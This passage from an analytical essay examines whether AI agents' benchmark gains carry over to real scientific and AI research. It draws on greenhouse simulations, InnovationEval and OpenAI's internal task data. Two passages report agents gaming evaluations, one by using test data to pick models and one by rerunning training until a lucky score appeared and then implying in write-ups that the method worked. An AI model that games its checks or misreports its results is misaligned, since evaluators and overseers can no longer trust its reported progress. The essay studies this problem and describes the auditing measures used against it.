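Much of the Mars gain came from replacing an object detector with a better existing one. Most other improvements also came from standard techniques, such as adjusting the learning rate or enlarging the model. Zhong and colleagues rarely saw an agent use a method specific to the scientific problem. When they gave the agents short guides to developing ideas and managing experiments, Opus 4.6's average gain rose to 20.1 percent. Some of the weakness was therefore in how the agents worked by default, which a better scaffold can correct.

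The project also shows how easily real research code can produce false progress. In a pilot with the original code and data, agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using the test data to choose a model. For the main study, Zhong and colleagues hid the test data, had a separate agent score the results, and had another agent audit every run. The auditors, which had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, found none in the main study. The published gains are therefore probably real, but evaluators who skip these precautions can't assume that their own gains are.

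### A year of experiments that can't be undone

Feedback is much scarcer in *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), which simulates greenhouses. The agent has four compartments for one year. It chooses six settings for each crop, including temperature, carbon dioxide and hours of artificial light. A crop takes 180 days, and the agent can't change the settings after planting. It can destroy the crop, but it gets nothing back. The agent doesn't know the site's plant variety or equipment, so it has to learn from its own crops. At the end it recommends one set of settings, and the score is the average profit per square metre over three years of unseen weather.

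Ding and Feng tested three low-cost models on 48 sites. They compared the models with a program that uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Each method's starting score is what its settings would have scored without any experiments.

| Method | Starting score (€/m²) | Final score (€/m²) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 | 4.28 |
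| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 1.27 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 2.66 |

All three models finished well below the optimiser, but the comparison favoured the optimiser. It started from a standard grower's setting that the models didn't have, and Ding and Feng had tuned it on other sites. For DeepSeek, the worse start explains about €4.0 of the €5.6 shortfall. For GLM, it explains only about €1.0 of €4.0, and the rest comes from learning less during the year. In a pilot, an optimiser without the extra knowledge did worse than the grower's setting, so the problem is hard for ordinary software too.

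The models planted their crops in two batches, all at about the same time. They could take measurements while the first batch was growing, but by then they had no free compartment in which to use what they learned. The measurements didn't help the optimiser either. Other methods didn't choose significantly better recommendations from the same evidence, so the models' main weaknesses were probably their starting points and their choice of experiments.

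These results are weak evidence about the strongest models, because DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off, GLM could use at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning per call, and no call could produce more than 2,048 output tokens. A leading model with more room to plan might stagger its crops, as the optimiser did. The study also didn't include human growers, so it can't show whether people would have learned more from a year of crops. A useful next experiment would be to test whether a leading model, given the grower's setting, gains as much as the optimiser.

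### Finding an idea and judging its worth

A research project can have a clear measure of success and still be hard because nobody has specified a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have not seen. The unseen paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

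On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and without the gains from lucky reruns, it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both implied in their write-ups that their methods worked.

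Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, appeared to know the SDPO paper from their training but still didn't match its results. Neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. A lack of ideas was therefore not the only problem. These results are good reason to doubt that the agents could complete such a project alone, although a single paper can't show how often they would fail on others.

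*Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents even less defined goals. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The papers' own authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' poor sense of what is worth publishing and their failure to abandon unpromising approaches. The graders had spent months on their own answers, which made them well informed but perhaps also hard to please. Still, the scores were so low that more lenient grading probably wouldn't have changed the overall result.

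METR found a similar weakness in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment and colleagues that includes longer tasks and tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design result would be easier to interpret if the same staff had also rated proposals from people without knowing who wrote them, since most human proposals may not be useful either.

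A ladder rarely tests this kind of judgment, because its builder has already decided what work is worth doing.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies can observe agents on real projects. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do.

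In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) examined where agents' performance remains uneven, and *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the main figures. Agents completed 46 percent of these tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. They failed these tasks even though a computer can test much of the code, so easy checking doesn't guarantee success in real work.

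The November figures are consistent with the September announcement, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail half of those that take three hours. But the November figures are much lower than a ladder would predict. If success falls with task length as steeply as in METR's early data, a 46 percent success rate at about three hours implies a 50 percent time horizon of roughly two and a half hours. METR's lowest estimate of that horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, was 11.3 hours.

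Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates a much larger gap. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

That comparison probably overstates the difference. The METR horizon is extrapolated from the models' scores on other benchmarks, not measured directly. METR's human times are also those of skilled newcomers, who can need 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the code. If OpenAI's hours refer to its own researchers, converting them to newcomers' hours could reduce the factor of 33 to between about two and seven.

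Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This matters more, because it suggests that the delay is growing. But four months is very short for measuring a trend, and OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If people hand over harder three-hour tasks as agents improve, the success rate on three-hour tasks will rise slowly even when the agents are improving fast.

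### Why progress may carry over

Other evidence suggests that agents are improving rapidly on tasks outside ladders. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026).

METR's formula allows a rough comparison with a ladder. The odds against success fell from 39 to 1 to about 5.2 to 1, an improvement by a factor of 7.5. If the curve is as steep as in METR's early data, with $b = 0.86$, the time horizon grew by a factor of

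$7.5^{1/0.86} \approx 10.4$

in nine months, or one doubling every 2.7 months. That is at least as fast as METR's own trend. The steepness for freelance work is a guess, and a starting score of 2.5 percent depends on few successes. Still, agents that failed most of these projects were improving at them quickly, which is what a large but constant delay would look like.

A ladder can also underestimate what agents can do. Cotra notes that agents have handled some very well-specified software projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. They did better than you would expect from their measured time horizons. Many engineering jobs are specified almost as exactly, because a bridge or a circuit has to meet a written standard and engineers can simulate it before building it. A ladder may be a good guide for such jobs, as long as the simulation matches reality.

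Progress on checkable work may also speed up the rest. An agent that writes experiment code in an hour lets a scientist try more ideas, even if the scientist has to supply them all. Mowshowitz reports METR's view that most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic probably comes from AI doing AI research. But that acceleration, roughly twofold, was measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, so it partly reflects progress on checkable tasks. Outsiders also can't examine a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

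Counts of scientific output are easier to get but can mislead. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that reports of software security flaws have risen sharply, but reports of more severe flaws have risen less. Databases of flaws that attackers have exploited have grown much more slowly. In some areas of mathematics, the number of new papers on a major preprint server doubled in less than a year, but their value is hard to judge.

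The tests with poor results are new and mostly small. An AGENT4SCI run used at most 96 GPU-hours, and its agents used models that now have stronger successors. InnovationEval covers one paper, and Kirgis and colleagues covered two. Companies' own tests can be even smaller. Prime Intellect notes that Anthropic's internal research test has a model optimise training on a machine without GPUs, while OpenAI's uses one GPU for less than a day. Larger budgets might improve the results, although InnovationEval's agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments and still fell far short.

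### Choosing a second test

Running the same agents on a second test is the most direct way to find out whether a ladder's trend carries over. If the second test differs from the ladder in only one respect, the evaluator can tell what causes any gap in results. For the chemical plant, a second ladder could keep the same physics, equipment and sizes but make feedback scarce. The agent gets a simulated plant whose properties it doesn't know. It may run eight trials in two batches of four, and it sees the results only when a batch ends. It then recommends operating settings, which the evaluator scores under new conditions.

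Every method should get the same background knowledge, including any standard setting, as SlowLab's uneven start shows. The evaluator should also run a simple optimiser and, if possible, test a few engineers. Without these comparisons, a low score could mean either that the agents are weak or that eight trials are too few for anyone.

A set of real projects gives broader evidence than a ladder, but it should be a random sample of the projects a laboratory finished last year, not projects chosen because agents fail them. The people who did the work can report how many hours each project took, and experts can compare the agent's result with the original without knowing which is which. Some projects should be short enough for older agents to complete.

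The answers must also be new to the models. There are several ways to arrange this:

- Unpublished projects work well until someone publishes them. InnovationEval's paper became useless for testing discovery as soon as newer models had learned it, so the builder needs fresh projects for each generation and should run an older agent on them as a bridge.
- *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* has models propose design concepts for the 2026 Formula 1 season and compares them with the teams' real innovations. No model can have memorised a design that nobody has revealed, but a good idea that no team happened to use may get no credit.
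- *The Einstein Test* proposes giving an AI system only the knowledge available before a historical breakthrough and asking it to make the discovery. This requires training a new model on carefully filtered data, so it can't test the models that people already use.

To compare the trends, the evaluator can plot each agent's result on the second test against its result on the first, with both in doublings. A slope of 1 means that agents improve equally fast on both, so any gap is a constant delay. A slope of 0.5 means that two doublings on the ladder bring only one in the other work. If the agents' first results are $x_i$, with average $\bar{x}$, and the points scatter around the line by $\sigma$ doublings, the standard error of the slope is about

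$\dfrac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$

With a scatter of 0.7 doublings, eight agents spread evenly over six doublings give an error of 0.13 in the slope, which is small enough to tell a slope of 1 from one of 0.5. Four agents spread over two doublings give an error of 0.47, which is too large to tell them apart. At METR's latest rate, six doublings take nearly two years, so the evaluator should include older agents from the start and use the same pipeline for all agents.

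Before the second test begins, the evaluator should write down how well they expect each agent to do, based on its ladder results. Otherwise they can too easily explain away a poor result by deciding that the projects were unfair, or drop the projects on which every agent failed.
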